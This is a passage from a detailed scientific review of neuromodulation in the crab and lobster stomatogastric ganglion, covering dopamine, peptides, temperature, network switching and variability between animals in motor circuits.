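which is about 29 nS after 100 milliseconds. If dopamine halved the PD input and left the AB input alone, the inhibition would reach 29 nS after about 74 milliseconds, and LP could start roughly 26 milliseconds sooner. These values come from crabs and models, while Marder and Eisen worked on lobsters, so the calculation only shows the direction and rough size of the shift. Dopamine also advances LP directly by reducing its A current.

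### A slower correction

LP's phase advance under dopamine does not last. In *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop*, Krenz, Hooper and colleagues (2013) applied 5 µM dopamine to spiny lobster ganglia for an hour. After ten minutes, the pyloric period was about 10 per cent shorter, the LP burst was about 30 per cent shorter, and LP started at a phase about 20 per cent earlier. After an hour, the period and the burst were still short, but LP started at its original phase.

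The outward A current slows the LP neuron's rebound and the inward H current speeds it up, so LP's firing phase depends on their ratio. Dopamine reduces the A current at once through receptors that need a high concentration, which makes LP fire early. It also acts on more sensitive receptors on the same cell, which make the H current adjust to the cell's activity. The H current then falls until the original ratio is restored, which also restores LP's phase.

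To show that both dopamine and activity were necessary, Krenz and colleagues silenced the ganglion with tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, and controlled LP's voltage. In some cells they imposed steps that copied the cell's own slow oscillation, and they held the others at rest. After ten minutes in dopamine, the maximal H conductance had fallen in the oscillating cells and risen in the resting ones. The two groups differed significantly in dopamine (p < 0.004) but not without it, although the fall in the oscillating cells was only just significant by itself (p = 0.049).

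Evidence from the working circuit supports the same account. When the experimenters blocked the H current with caesium, LP still fired early under dopamine, but its phase no longer recovered. The phase also failed to recover when they injected current into LP to keep its burst from shortening.

This correction takes less than an hour, while the calcium rule that may regulate channel numbers takes many hours or days. It is one possible reason correlations between currents could disappear within about two hours of losing modulators. If one current follows another only when a modulator is present, their correlation disappears without it.

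### Cutting the modulatory input

Cutting the stomatogastric nerve or blocking its spikes with tetrodotoxin removes the modulators that projection neurons release. In a 2015 study, Marder's laboratory did this in 115 crab preparations. Within 30 minutes, the mean pyloric frequency fell from 1.20 to 0.52 Hz. The rhythm slowed in every preparation but stopped in only nine.

Many physiologists had believed that cutting the nerve usually silences the crab's pyloric rhythm. The group said this belief came from the choice of published examples, because a modulator's effect is easiest to see in a ganglion whose rhythm has nearly stopped, and researchers used those recordings for their figures.

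The cut also changed the timing of the bursts. Before it, the phase at which LP started was unrelated to the frequency (R = 0.06). Afterwards the two were strongly related (R = 0.83), with LP starting earlier in the cycle in slower preparations. The kernel's burst fills a smaller fraction of a very long cycle, so the followers escape from inhibition at an earlier phase.

Researchers disagree on whether the rhythm later recovers. The calcium rule predicts that a neuron that becomes too quiet will add inward channels, and several groups reported rhythms that came back days after the cut. The 2015 study followed 19 cut preparations and 9 intact ones for six days and found no recovery. In 2023 Jorge Golowasch's laboratory repeated the test and found recovery.

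| | Marder's laboratory, 2015 | Golowasch's laboratory, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut preparations followed at 12°C | 19, for six days | 6, for at least 24 hours |
| Saline | fresh, flowing continuously | recirculated, flowing continuously |
| Frequency | stayed low | fell, then partly recovered by 24 hours |
| Phases | stayed shifted | fell, then recovered almost fully by 24 hours |

Some of the earlier evidence for recovery may be an artifact of how experimenters kept the ganglia alive. Replacing the saline once a day sped up the rhythm, sometimes for hours, in all ten preparations in which Marder's group tested it. Someone who recorded only after each change could mistake this for recovery. The criteria for recovery were also loose. One was a steady rhythm lasting five hours, but the fastest five-hour stretch in each of the 2015 preparations had about the same frequency and phases as the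 rhythm 30 minutes after the cut. Another was the first brief bout of faster bursting, but such bouts became more common with time even in intact preparations, and their onset did not predict when the fastest stretch came.

Neither problem explains the 2023 result, because those preparations had a constant flow of saline and the experimenters compared frequency and phases with their values before the cut. They also warmed and cooled other preparations between 9 and 30°C. Soon after the cut, the phases varied more across temperatures than before, but by 24 hours this variation had fallen towards normal.

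The 2015 study's larger sample and longer recordings make its result the better guide to the typical crab. Still, its conditions may not have triggered full compensation. Most of its rhythms slowed without stopping, and the group suggested that the adjustment might require a long period of near silence. Their data offer little support for this, because the slowest preparations recovered no better than the others, though few were completely silent. Wild crabs can also differ from year to year. After one unusually warm winter, the rhythms of crabs in Marder's laboratory withstood heat far better than those of earlier years, so two laboratories working years apart may not have studied equivalent animals.

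## One set of connections, several rhythms

A neuromodulator can do more than shift the phases of the pyloric rhythm. It can also change which neurons take part in it.

The foregut has four regions, which are the oesophagus, which swallows food, the cardiac sac, which stores it, the gastric mill and the pylorus. Each region has its own rhythm, and physiologists at first assigned each neuron to one network according to the rhythm it fired in. Between 1989 and 1991, four studies showed that these assignments hold only under particular conditions.

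### Switching, fusion and a rebuilt network

Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins reported in 1989 that a neuron can leave one network and join another. They recorded from a European spiny lobster's VD neuron, which normally bursts with the pyloric rhythm, and stimulated a nerve that carries sensory signals. VD then switched to firing with the cardiac sac rhythm.

The cause was a change in VD's own membrane. Normally a small depolarization sets off a long, self-sustaining rise in VD's voltage, which helps the cell burst in each pyloric cycle. The sensory input suppressed this property. VD could no longer follow the pyloric rhythm, but input from the cardiac sac network could still make it fire.

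Strengthening synapses can also merge separate networks. Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder (1990), in *Neuropeptide fusion of two motor-pattern generator circuits*, applied the peptide RPCH to the nervous system of another spiny lobster. Neurons of the cardiac sac and gastric mill networks, which had produced separate rhythms, then fired together in a single rhythm, because RPCH had greatly strengthened the synapses from cardiac sac neurons onto gastric mill neurons. A map of the connections made without RPCH would have shown two weakly linked circuits.

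In 1991 Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Moulins found a more drastic reorganization in the European lobster. When a pair of modulatory neurons called PS is silent, the oesophageal, gastric mill and pyloric networks each produce their own rhythm. When PS fires, it breaks up these rhythms, and neurons from all three networks form a new one. The researchers proposed that the new rhythm produces swallowing, since it coordinates regions of the foregut that otherwise move independently.

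Also in 1991, James Weimann, Meyrand and Marder recorded from identified STG neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis*. Many of them could fire with the pyloric rhythm, with the gastric mill rhythm or with both at once. IC and VD fired with both in recordings by Powell and colleagues. The groups of "pyloric" and "gastric mill" neurons in this crab overlap, and the overlap changes with conditions.

Firing in time with a rhythm is fairly weak evidence that a neuron belongs to the circuit that generates it, because a motor neuron may only be following other cells. A better test is to change the neuron's activity and see whether the rhythm changes. Weimann and Marder argued in 1994 that the crab's switching neurons are integral members of more than one network.

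### A pyloric neuron that takes up a second rhythm

The crab's two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons are electrically coupled to the pacemaker kernel and, despite their name, normally burst only with the pyloric rhythm. The projection neuron MCN5 releases a peptide called Gly¹-SIFamide, which makes the LPG neurons produce long, slow bursts as well. These slow bursts form the third phase of an unusual gastric mill rhythm. The lateral gastric (LG) and inferior cardiac (IC) neurons fire in the first phase, and the dorsal gastric (DG) neuron fires in the second.

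Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, asked how this slow rhythm affects the pyloric one. They cut the nerves that carry modulatory input and bathed the STG in the peptide. To reproduce the effect of MCN5, they also had to silence LP, because MCN5 inhibits LP with glutamate while the peptide alone excites it. They did this either by injecting current or by filling LP with a dye and killing it with light.

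The pyloric cycles became shorter during LPG's slow bursts and longer during IC's. When the experimenters killed both LPG neurons, the short cycles disappeared, as expected if LPG's slow bursts depolarize the kernel through the electrical coupling. More surprisingly, the long cycles disappeared too, although IC still fired at the same rate and for just as long. IC probably slows the kernel indirectly, by inhibiting LPG and so lowering its voltage, which affects the kernel through the same coupling. This coupling passes current more easily from the kernel to LPG than in the other direction, so the wiring diagram alone would not have suggested that LPG had so much influence.

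The route from IC through LPG is an inference, since the group did not remove that synapse by itself. The group also excluded two of the eleven preparations from the comparison because their pyloric cycles did not both shorten and lengthen even with LPG intact. The result therefore explains the effect where it occurs but does not show how common it is.

### The same peptide in fed and unfed crabs

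The response to Gly¹-SIFamide also depends on what else is in the blood. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, dissolved the peptide in saline, in blood from crabs that had not eaten for at least a day, or in blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier. They applied each mixture to isolated ganglia for 15 minutes. All the ganglia came from unfed crabs, so any effect of feeding came from the blood.

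The group divided each recording into four 200-second segments and used a clustering algorithm to sort the segments by whether the gastric mill rhythm was regular, irregular or absent.

| Peptide and solution | Segments with a regular rhythm | Ganglia with at least one such segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µM in saline | 9% | 4 of 24 |
| 1 µM in blood from unfed crabs | 55% | 7 of 10 |
| 1 µM in blood from fed crabs | 86% | 11 of 11 |
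| 10 µM in saline | 66% | 12 of 16 |

Blood from unfed crabs had about the same effect as a tenfold higher dose of the peptide. Mass spectrometry found no peptide in the blood, though it did detect 5 nM when the group added that amount as a check. Blood alone did not start a gastric mill rhythm. Other hormones in the blood probably make the circuit more responsive to the peptide.

The difference between blood and saline is clear, but the difference between fed and unfed crabs is less certain. The statistical comparison treated segments as separate observations, although four segments from one ganglion are not independent. Comparing whole ganglia instead (11 of 11 against 7 of 10) gives a p-value of about 0.09 in Fisher's exact test. This probably understates the evidence because it ignores how long the rhythm lasted in each ganglion. More preparations would help.

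The effect of blood also depends on the projection neurons. Earlier work found that blood barely changes the pyloric rhythm when the commissural ganglia are attached. In the isolated STG, Fickling and colleagues found that blood from unfed crabs lowered the pyloric frequency from 0.57 to 0.27 Hz.

### Several ways to switch one neuron

The VD neuron switched networks because its membrane properties changed, while the lobster's two rhythms fused because synapses grew stronger. In *Multiple mechanisms switch an electrically coupled, synaptically inhibited neuron*, Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder (2013) used a model to test whether different changes could also produce the same switch in a single neuron.

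The model circuit has five neurons. Two form a fast oscillator, two form a slow one, and the fifth, the hub neuron, connects to both through electrical coupling and inhibitory synapses, so the two rhythms compete for it. The modellers varied the strengths of the coupling and the synapses and mapped which neurons fired together at each combination. Several different changes to the network could switch the hub from one rhythm to the other.

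A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the hub has a leak of 10 nS that reverses at −50 mV and is coupled to one fast cell and one slow cell, each of which swings between −60 and −40 mV. If G_f and G_s are the two coupling conductances in nS, and the voltages change slowly enough for the hub to follow, the fast cell moves the hub by

20 × G_f / (10 + G_f + G_s) mV

and the slow cell moves it by the same expression with G_s on top. The table starts with G_f = 2 and G_s = 4, which makes the hub follow mainly the slow cell. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

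| Change | Hub's swing with the fast cell (mV) | Hub's swing with the slow cell (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Raise coupling to the fast cell to 8 nS | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Lower coupling to the slow cell to 1 nS | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Add 4 nS of inhibition (reversal −80 mV) whenever the fast cell is low | 8.3 | 4 to 5 |

All three changes make the fast rhythm dominate, so an experimenter who saw only the hub's new rhythm could not tell which had occurred. Blocking the inhibitory synapses with a drug would return the hub to the slow rhythm in the last case and do nothing in the other two. The same experiment could therefore make those synapses appear essential to the switch in one animal and irrelevant in another. Gutierrez and her colleagues make a similar point about experiments that use drugs, genetic changes or light to manipulate circuits.

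The calculation leaves out the voltage-dependent currents that make neurons burst, so the sizes of the swings are only a rough guide to which rhythm the hub would follow. The five-neuron model includes such currents, but it represents a generic circuit, and its results do not show which of these changes crabs use.

### The same rhythm from different mechanisms

Conversely, different inputs can produce matching rhythms in living tissue, as in the crab's gastric mill circuit. In 2007, Shari Saideman, Dawn Blitz and Michael Nusbaum started the chewing rhythm both by stimulating the projection neuron MCN1 and by bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK. MCN1 does not contain CabPK, and the CabPK rhythm does not need MCN1. Yet the two rhythms had the same period, the same durations of protraction (when LG fires and the teeth move together) and retraction (when Int1 fires), and the same firing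 rates in all the neurons measured. Two types of gastric mill neuron stayed silent in both.

Rodriguez, Blitz and Nusbaum (2013), in *Convergent Rhythm Generation from Divergent Cellular Mechanisms*, worked out how LG bursts in each case. Under MCN1 stimulation, the bursts come from I_MI, a current that grows in LG while MCN1 releases its peptide, until it overcomes Int1's inhibition and triggers a burst. The burst inhibits MCN1's terminals, so I_MI decays, the burst ends and peptide release recovers.

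CabPK also activates I_MI in LG, but the peptide stays in the bath, so I_MI no longer rises and falls with MCN1's release. This steady current is too weak to make LG burst. The bursts depend on a second inward current, which activates at fairly low voltages. Inhibition from Int1 lowers LG's voltage and gradually removes this second current's inactivation. When AB briefly inhibits Int1, LG is released from inhibition, the second current activates and LG fires a rebound burst, which ends as the current inactivates.

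Several experiments support this account. Rodriguez and colleagues measured both currents in LG with a voltage clamp. When they used the dynamic clamp to cancel either current during a CabPK rhythm, the rhythm stopped. When they switched on I_MI with a drug and added an artificial version of the transient current, LG produced bursts like those of the gastric mill rhythm. The two currents together are therefore enough to make LG burst this way while Int1 and AB continue to inhibit their targets.

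*Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network* (Rodriguez, 2014) reports that the two mechanisms also differ in which neurons they need and in how they respond to further inputs.

| | MCN1 stimulation | CabPK in the bath |
|---|---|---|
| Current that triggers LG's burst | I_MI | transient inward current |
| Role of I_MI | rises and falls in each cycle | steady background push |
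| MCN1's terminals | part of the rhythm generator | not needed |
| AB, the pyloric pacemaker neuron | affects the period | necessary |
| DG neuron | does not regulate the rhythm | regulates the rhythm |
| Adding the hormone CCAP | slower rhythm, longer protraction | faster rhythm, shorter retraction |
| Stimulating the muscle receptor GPR | longer retraction | longer retraction |

CCAP probably acts on LG the same way in both rhythms, by adding to I_MI. The mechanisms of the two rhythms suggest why the results are opposite. In the MCN1 rhythm, the LG burst lasts as long as I_MI is large enough, so more I_MI prolongs protraction. In the CabPK rhythm, the burst ends mainly because the transient current inactivates. Extra I_MI instead brings LG closer to threshold, so LG escapes from inhibition sooner and retraction is shorter.

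GPR, a sensory neuron that detects stretch and tension in the stomach muscles, prolongs retraction in both rhythms, but through different synapses. In the MCN1 rhythm, it inhibits MCN1's terminals. In a model of the CabPK rhythm, GPR's synapses onto LG and Int1 together produced the effect. Comparing the two normal rhythms and then their responses to GPR would therefore not have revealed that the mechanisms differ.

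Most, but not all, of the phase relationships matched. Physiologists have not identified the projection neurons that contain CabPK, so they add the peptide to the bath instead of stimulating the neurons. Two or three such neurons send axons to the STG and may release other transmitters that change the mechanism. The experiments do show that the same connections can support both mechanisms, whichever one a crab uses when it chews.

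### What a wiring diagram determines

In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder asked what else biologists need to know once they have a complete map of a nervous system's connections. Their examples include the STG and the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram appeared in 1986. They emphasized three things that a diagram leaves out or makes hard to interpret: the electrical dynamics of each neuron, neuromodulation, and parallel pathways that can do the same job.

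A wiring diagram specifies which synaptic and coupling terms appear in each neuron's membrane equation, but the maximal conductances and channel gating depend on which modulators are present. A single diagram therefore corresponds to a large family of equations. Most of the 20 million model circuits in the 2004 search, for example, had the same diagram.

The diagram does limit the possible explanations. Gnanabharathi and colleagues could trace the slowing of the kernel to LPG because physiologists had already mapped the connections from IC to LPG and from LPG to the kernel. Without the diagram, they would have had many more routes to test, including some through neurons nobody had recorded. The diagram also shows where to look for parallel pathways, such as GPR's synapses onto MCN1, LG and Int1, but not which of them matters during a given rhythm.

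Adding the strength of each synapse and the receptors on each cell would make the diagram more useful. But synaptic strengths can change, as they do when RPCH acts on the lobster's synapses, so the values would apply only to the state in which they were measured. Knowing a cell's receptors would not be enough to predict its response, and peptides that arrive by diffusion or in the blood can act where the diagram shows no connection.

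Even a complete list of receptors and modulators might not be enough to predict the circuit's response, which can depend on its recent history. Fickling and colleagues found that after one exposure to Gly¹-SIFamide in blood, or to the tenfold dose in saline, the peptide started a gastric mill rhythm much less often the next time. In four ganglia, 2 to 6 hours of washing did not reverse the change. The ganglion still responded to the peptide in these experiments, because its pyloric rhythm sped up.

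## Modulation and stress applied to circuits that differ

A neuromodulator acts on channels and synapses whose strengths differ from crab to crab. A peptide that opens the same channels in two crabs adds its current to a different mixture of other currents in each, so two rhythms that matched beforehand may change in different ways. Warming may also change matching rhythms differently, and it affects every channel and synapse at once.

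### One modulator in many two-cell circuits

Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, tested modulators on living neurons with artificial connections. They used the dynamic clamp to make pairs of gastric mill (GM) neurons from the crab's STG inhibit each other and to give each cell an artificial H current. With suitable conductances, the cells burst in turn, like the half-centre of the gastric mill rhythm. They varied the strength of the synapses and of the H current, mapped which combinations produced alternating bursts, and repeated the map with serotonin or oxotremorine in the bath. Oxotremorine, like pilocarpine, activates the slower type of acetylcholine receptor.

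Both substances excite GM neurons, but they change the cell in different ways. Each widened the range of combinations that produced alternating bursts and made the circuits burst faster on average, though a few combinations slowed down. The modulators therefore had a reliable effect on the population but not on every circuit in it. Grashow and colleagues suggest that this is why a drug that works in most people can have abnormal effects in a few.

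The experimenters could not explain the exceptions from the maps because they knew the two conductances that the computer supplied but not those of the GM neurons' own channels.

Whether such hidden differences matter can also depend on the rest of the circuit. In one simulation, modellers took 143 hub neurons that burst at nearly the same frequency but had very different conductances, and put each one into the same network. The network behaved almost identically with any of the hubs when it had one set of synapses, but its behaviour depended on the hub's conductances when it had another.

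### Escape and release

Two neurons that inhibit each other can alternate only if something ends each burst. This can happen in two ways, depending on the synaptic threshold, the voltage above which a cell inhibits its partner. In escape, the threshold is near the bottom of the cells' slow voltage wave, so the silent cell has to rise only a little before it inhibits the active cell and ends its burst. In release, the threshold is near the top of the wave, so the active cell stops inhibiting its partner as soon as its voltage falls a little, and the silent cell can fire.

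Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, built circuits of both kinds from pairs of GM neurons. They used the same method as Grashow and colleagues but moved the synaptic threshold to choose the mechanism. To compare circuits, they calculated

E = (V̄ − V_th) / V̄

where V̄ is the average voltage of the two cells and V_th is the synaptic threshold. If V̄ is −45 mV, a threshold of −52 mV gives E ≈ −0.16 and a threshold of −34 mV gives E ≈ 0.24. Values below about −0.04 mean escape and values above about 0.1 mean release. Between them, the two mechanisms mix.

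The group then varied the synaptic and H conductances from 150 to 1,050 nS in ten circuits of each kind. The release circuits burst over a wide range of combinations. The escape circuits burst only when the two conductances rose together, probably because a cell under stronger inhibition needs more H current to overcome it. A larger H current sped up the escape circuits, since the silent cell reached threshold sooner, but slowed the release circuits, since it prolonged the active cell's burst.

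For many combinations of conductances, escape and release circuits did not differ significantly in frequency, spikes per burst or firing rate within the burst. Morozova and colleagues conclude that recordings of undisturbed spiking are practically useless for identifying the mechanism. This is a little too strong for their own circuits, where the duty cycle averaged 19.5 per cent in escape and 42.4 per cent in release. In a natural half-centre, however, the duty cycle also depends on the neurons' own channels, so a low duty cycle would not be enough to identify escape.

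### Warming and modulating the two kinds of circuit

Morozova and colleagues warmed the circuits from 10 to 20°C. In one version of the experiment, they kept the artificial currents the same at every temperature, so only the neurons' own properties changed. In two others, they doubled the artificial currents' conductances as the circuits warmed, either alone or along with the speed at which the currents switched on. They also tested the effect of an artificial I_MI on circuits at a constant temperature.

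| Change | Release circuits | Escape circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, artificial currents constant | 9 of 15 stopped bursting together | kept bursting at a steady frequency |
| Warming, artificial conductances doubled | kept bursting, more slowly | kept bursting at a steady frequency |
| Warming, artificial conductances and speeds doubled | kept bursting at about the same frequency | kept bursting, much faster |
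| 150 nS of I_MI in both cells | slowed from 0.289 to 0.220 Hz | 0.236 Hz before, 0.237 Hz after |

The release circuits failed in the first version because warming lowered the neurons' average resting voltage from −59.0 to −63.7 mV and shrank their spikes from an average of 17.9 to 12.3 mV. The lower resting voltage left the synaptic threshold even higher relative to the slow wave. With the threshold near the top of the wave, spikes cause most of the inhibition, so smaller spikes weaken the inhibition and leave less H current to drive the next burst.

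Some escape circuits also failed when heated. When one of the two cells was much more excitable than the other, it often silenced its partner permanently as the temperature rose.

Release circuits were fragile and escape circuits robust mainly in the first version of the experiment, which left out the effect of temperature on synapses and H channels. Currents in STG neurons typically double over 10°C. When this doubling was included, both kinds of circuit kept bursting, but only the release circuits held their frequency. Which kind is more robust therefore depends on whether the animal needs a steady frequency or only a continuing rhythm.

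I_MI made the bursts of the release circuits larger and restored alternating bursts in all four overheated release circuits tested. In circuits with a mixed mechanism, it made the rhythm less stable, roughly doubling the variation in frequency. This happened mainly when the two cells already differed, because I_MI enlarged the difference.

Morozova and colleagues suggest that the exceptions in the 2009 experiment were partly due to circuits with different mechanisms or unequal cells. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because serotonin and oxotremorine sped up the average circuit in 2009, whereas I_MI slowed the release and mixed circuits and did not change the frequency of the escape circuits. The two modulators must have effects that artificial I_MI does not reproduce.

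### Warming the whole ganglion

The pyloric rhythm of *Cancer borealis* keeps its phases between 7 and 23°C, and in 2012 Lamont Tang and his colleagues in Marder's laboratory tested it at higher temperatures. They kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks, then isolated the ganglia and warmed them. Between 11 and 23°C, the frequency and phases did not depend on the temperature at which the crab had lived. Above 23°C, ganglia from cold-adapted crabs produced less regular rhythms than those from warm-adapted crabs, and the phases varied more from animal to animal. At still higher temperatures the rhythm broke down, or "crashed", and returned when the ganglion cooled.

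The group thinks that crabs' conductances differ all along and that extreme heat reveals the differences. The recovery on cooling is evidence against permanent damage. But even small differences in conductance can produce greater variation near the point of failure. If one ganglion crashes at 24°C and another at 27°C, they will look alike at 20°C and completely different at 25°C.

Crash temperatures also differ between species. In *Cancer borealis* and the Dungeness crab, which live in cold water of fairly constant temperature, the rhythm crashes at about 25°C. In three species from more variable habitats, it lasts until about 30°C, according to Tompa's *When Nervous Systems Are Pushed to Their Limits*, an account of work in Wolfgang Stein's laboratory. Keeping green crabs in warmer water for a few weeks raised their crash temperature by a few degrees.

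Neuromodulators also change the crash temperature, at which the pyloric rhythm fails. In 2018 Sara Haddad and Marder found that removing the modulatory input made the rhythm less stable as they warmed the ganglion. Adding proctolin or oxotremorine made it more robust, while serotonin made it less robust. The crash temperature varied considerably between animals. A ganglion's heat tolerance therefore depends on both its conductances and the modulators present, so a crab that seems fragile in one experiment might not in another.

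Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015), in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, found that warming the isolated circuit by 3°C was enough to stop the MCN1-driven gastric mill rhythm, because warming increases the leak currents of the neurons that generate it. Activating modulatory pathways restored the rhythm. By contrast, when Powell and colleagues (2021) started the rhythm by stimulating sensory neurons called VCNs, it continued from 7 to 25°C. As the temperature rose from 7 to 23°C, the gastric mill and pyloric rhythms sped up together, so each gastric mill cycle still contained a whole number of pyloric cycles.

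Morozova and colleagues propose that the MCN1 rhythm works by release and the rhythm that the peptide CabPK produces works by escape. This would explain why the hormone CCAP, which activates I_MI, slows the MCN1 rhythm. They also suggest that a difference in mechanism could explain why the MCN1 rhythm tolerates much less heat than the VCN rhythm.

The evidence only partly fits this proposal. CCAP speeds up the CabPK rhythm, but I_MI left the frequency of the artificial escape circuits unchanged. In the MCN1 rhythm, the LG burst starts when I_MI overcomes the inhibition from Int1, which looks like escape, and ends when I_MI has decayed, which looks like release. The artificial circuits also received I_MI in both cells, whereas CCAP acts mainly on one side of the natural half-centre. Shifting the synaptic thresholds in the working gastric mill circuit, or measuring where they lie within the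 slow waves of LG and Int1, could test the proposal.

### Changing the pH, and hidden differences in models

Ion channels are sensitive to acidity as well as heat. In 2018 Jessica Haley, David Hampton and Marder exposed the STG and the cardiac ganglion of *Cancer borealis* to saline with a pH from 5.5 to 10.4. Both ganglia generally kept their rhythms between pH 6.1 and 8.8, a range over which the concentration of hydrogen ions changes about 500-fold. Outside that range, sensitivity varied widely between animals. The two ganglia also responded differently, so the effect of acid on a crab's heart rhythm did not predict its effect on the same crab's stomach rhythm.

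None of these experiments measured the conductances of the ganglia that failed early or of those that failed late. Differences in dissection quality or animal health could have produced some of the variation.

Simulations avoid this problem because the modeller knows every conductance. In 2020 Simone Onasch and Julijana Gjorgjieva changed one or several channel conductances in a large family of model circuits with non-identical neurons and synapses. Circuits with similar rhythms sometimes responded very differently to the same change. The responses differed because the balance between channel and synaptic conductances varied across circuits, which was not apparent from the undisturbed rhythms. This supports the interpretation of the temperature experiments by showing that hidden differences in conductance are enough to produce divergent responses. It cannot show that they did so in the crabs.

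### Several peptides at once

Modulators can also make circuit output more similar across animals. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, cutting the modulatory input to the crab's STG roughly doubled the variation in pyloric frequency between animals. The study tested whether a mixture of peptides reduces this variation more than a single peptide does.

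They compared proctolin alone, proctolin with CCAP, and proctolin with CCAP and a third peptide, RPCH, always at the same total concentration. All three peptides activate I_MI, but in different sets of neurons. The effect of the mixture depended on the dose:

- At 1 nM, adding peptides did not consistently reduce the variation between animals.
- At 30 nM, the variation in frequency and in all the burst phases fell with each added peptide. It also fell for most measures of spiking, except those of the PD neurons.
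- At 1 µM, proctolin alone brought the variation down to about the level of the intact ganglion, and adding CCAP gave no consistent further reduction.

The study's statistical tests compared averages, not variability. With 15 animals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate, so no single reduction in variability is convincing. The stronger evidence is that variability fell in many measures together, and fell again in most of them in a second set of 25 animals.

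Averaging might explain the reduced variation between animals. If the response to each peptide varies by 30 per cent between animals, and the three responses vary independently, their average varies by 30/√3, or about 17 per cent. The LP neuron responds to all three peptides, so it should show this effect when isolated. Any peptide reduced the variation in the isolated neuron, but adding more peptides did not consistently reduce it further. Averaging within single cells is therefore probably not the main cause, and the reduction may depend on how the neurons interact.

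Stronger modulation could account for part of the result, as the researchers acknowledge. If a dose of one peptide activates half of its receptors, splitting the same total dose between two peptides activates a third of each receptor type, or 2/3 in total, and splitting it three ways activates a quarter of each, or 3/4 in total. A cell with all three receptors therefore receives 50 per cent more activation from the three-peptide mixture than from one peptide. The PD neurons, which respond only to proctolin, receive half as much activation from this mixture as from the same total dose of proctolin alone. A mixture changes both the total strength of modulation and its distribution across the circuit, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

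*Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions* reports that in another crustacean circuit, the cardiac ganglion, serotonin and dopamine together change the output much as serotonin does alone, but the neurons stay synchronized. Dopamine probably preserves this synchrony by acting directly on the electrical coupling between the neurons.

### What each added condition rules out

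A crab's circuit has to work in cold and warm water and with many different mixtures of modulators. Only solutions that work in all of these conditions are available to it, so each new condition can remove solutions but not add any.

For the cell with conductances g₁, g₂ and g₃, a few requirements can reduce the set of solutions to one. If the cell must rest at −50 mV, the solutions form a plane. If it must also go to +10 mV when a drug blocks g₁, only the line in that plane where g₂ = g₃ remains. A separate test that blocks g₂ rules out nothing more, because every cell on that line responds alike. If an injected current of 10 µA/cm² must also move the resting voltage by 2 mV, only (3, 1, 1) remains.

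Vargas and Prinz (2007), in *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, simulated the effects of 4-aminopyridine and dopamine separately in each of the 452,516 pyloric circuits from the 2004 database. They kept the circuits whose period, burst frequencies and duty cycles changed as they do in real ganglia.

Only some of the circuits passed each test, though those that did were still diverse. Vargas and Prinz reported this work in an abstract that gives no counts, so it is unclear whether each treatment removed a tenth of the circuits or nearly all of them. The modellers also chose how much each treatment changed known conductances, and a different set of circuits could have passed at a different simulated dose.

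A rough count suggests why so much variety can survive. The reduced pyloric model has 31 parameters, and six numbers (the period and five event times) determine all fifteen features of its rhythm. Matching them exactly in one condition removes at most six dimensions from the space of solutions, leaving at least 25. Matching them in a second condition as well leaves at least 19, and it takes at least six conditions to reduce the solutions to isolated points. Real animals need only an approximate match, which leaves more room for variation. Similar conditions also impose overlapping constraints, so a circuit that works at 11°C and 15°C will probably work at 13°C as well.

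Testing a circuit with a modulator adds unknowns. The response to proctolin, for example, depends on how many proctolin receptors each neuron has, and these numbers were not among the 31 parameters. A circuit that responds wrongly with one set of receptors might respond correctly with another. Tests with modulators therefore constrain the channels and synapses less than the number of conditions implies, unless the experimenter also measures the receptors.

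### Modulators that adjust to the cell

In the simulations of Vargas and Prinz, a modulator changes every circuit by the same rule, and circuits that respond wrongly are excluded. A modulator could instead change each cell by a different amount, depending on the cell's state. Three cells that all rest at −50 mV illustrate the difference. The modulator acts only on g₃ and must move each cell to −40 mV.

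| Cell (g₁, g₂, g₃) | Voltage if every g₃ rises by 0.56 | Rise in g₃ needed to reach −40 mV |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | −40 mV | 0.56 |
| (6, 2, 2) | −45 mV | 1.11 |
| (3, 6, 0) | −44 mV | 1.00 |

A fixed rise that is right for the first cell moves the other two only about half as far as they need. The right amount for each cell depends on its other conductances.

Arthur Fyon, Guillaume Drion and their colleagues designed a controller that calculates this amount for bursting neurons. It uses the dynamic input conductances, the fast, slow and ultraslow totals that largely determine how a neuron fires. Each total is a weighted sum of the maximal conductances, so one can write

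target totals = S_mod ḡ_mod + S_rest ḡ_rest

Here ḡ_mod contains the few conductances that the modulator can change, ḡ_rest contains the others, and the matrices S_mod and S_rest contain the weights. The controller solves this equation for ḡ_mod, then gradually moves the real conductances towards the solution, correcting for the remaining error and the accumulated past error.

*Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* compares the controller with a fixed rule in 200 model STG neurons that spiked steadily but had different conductances. Both methods initially made the neurons burst by changing the slow calcium and A conductances. But bursting raised the calcium level, and the slower calcium rule then changed all the conductances to bring the calcium level back to its target. Under the fixed rule, some neurons kept bursting, while others stopped or ended up with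 unrealistic conductances. With the controller, which kept adjusting its two conductances while the calcium rule acted, the population kept bursting and returned to its calcium target.

The two systems can work together only if some combination of conductances satisfies both the calcium target and the firing pattern. Such a combination is more likely to exist in neurons with many interchangeable channels, because more combinations are possible. Degeneracy makes the effect of a fixed modulator unpredictable, but it is an advantage for a modulator with feedback.

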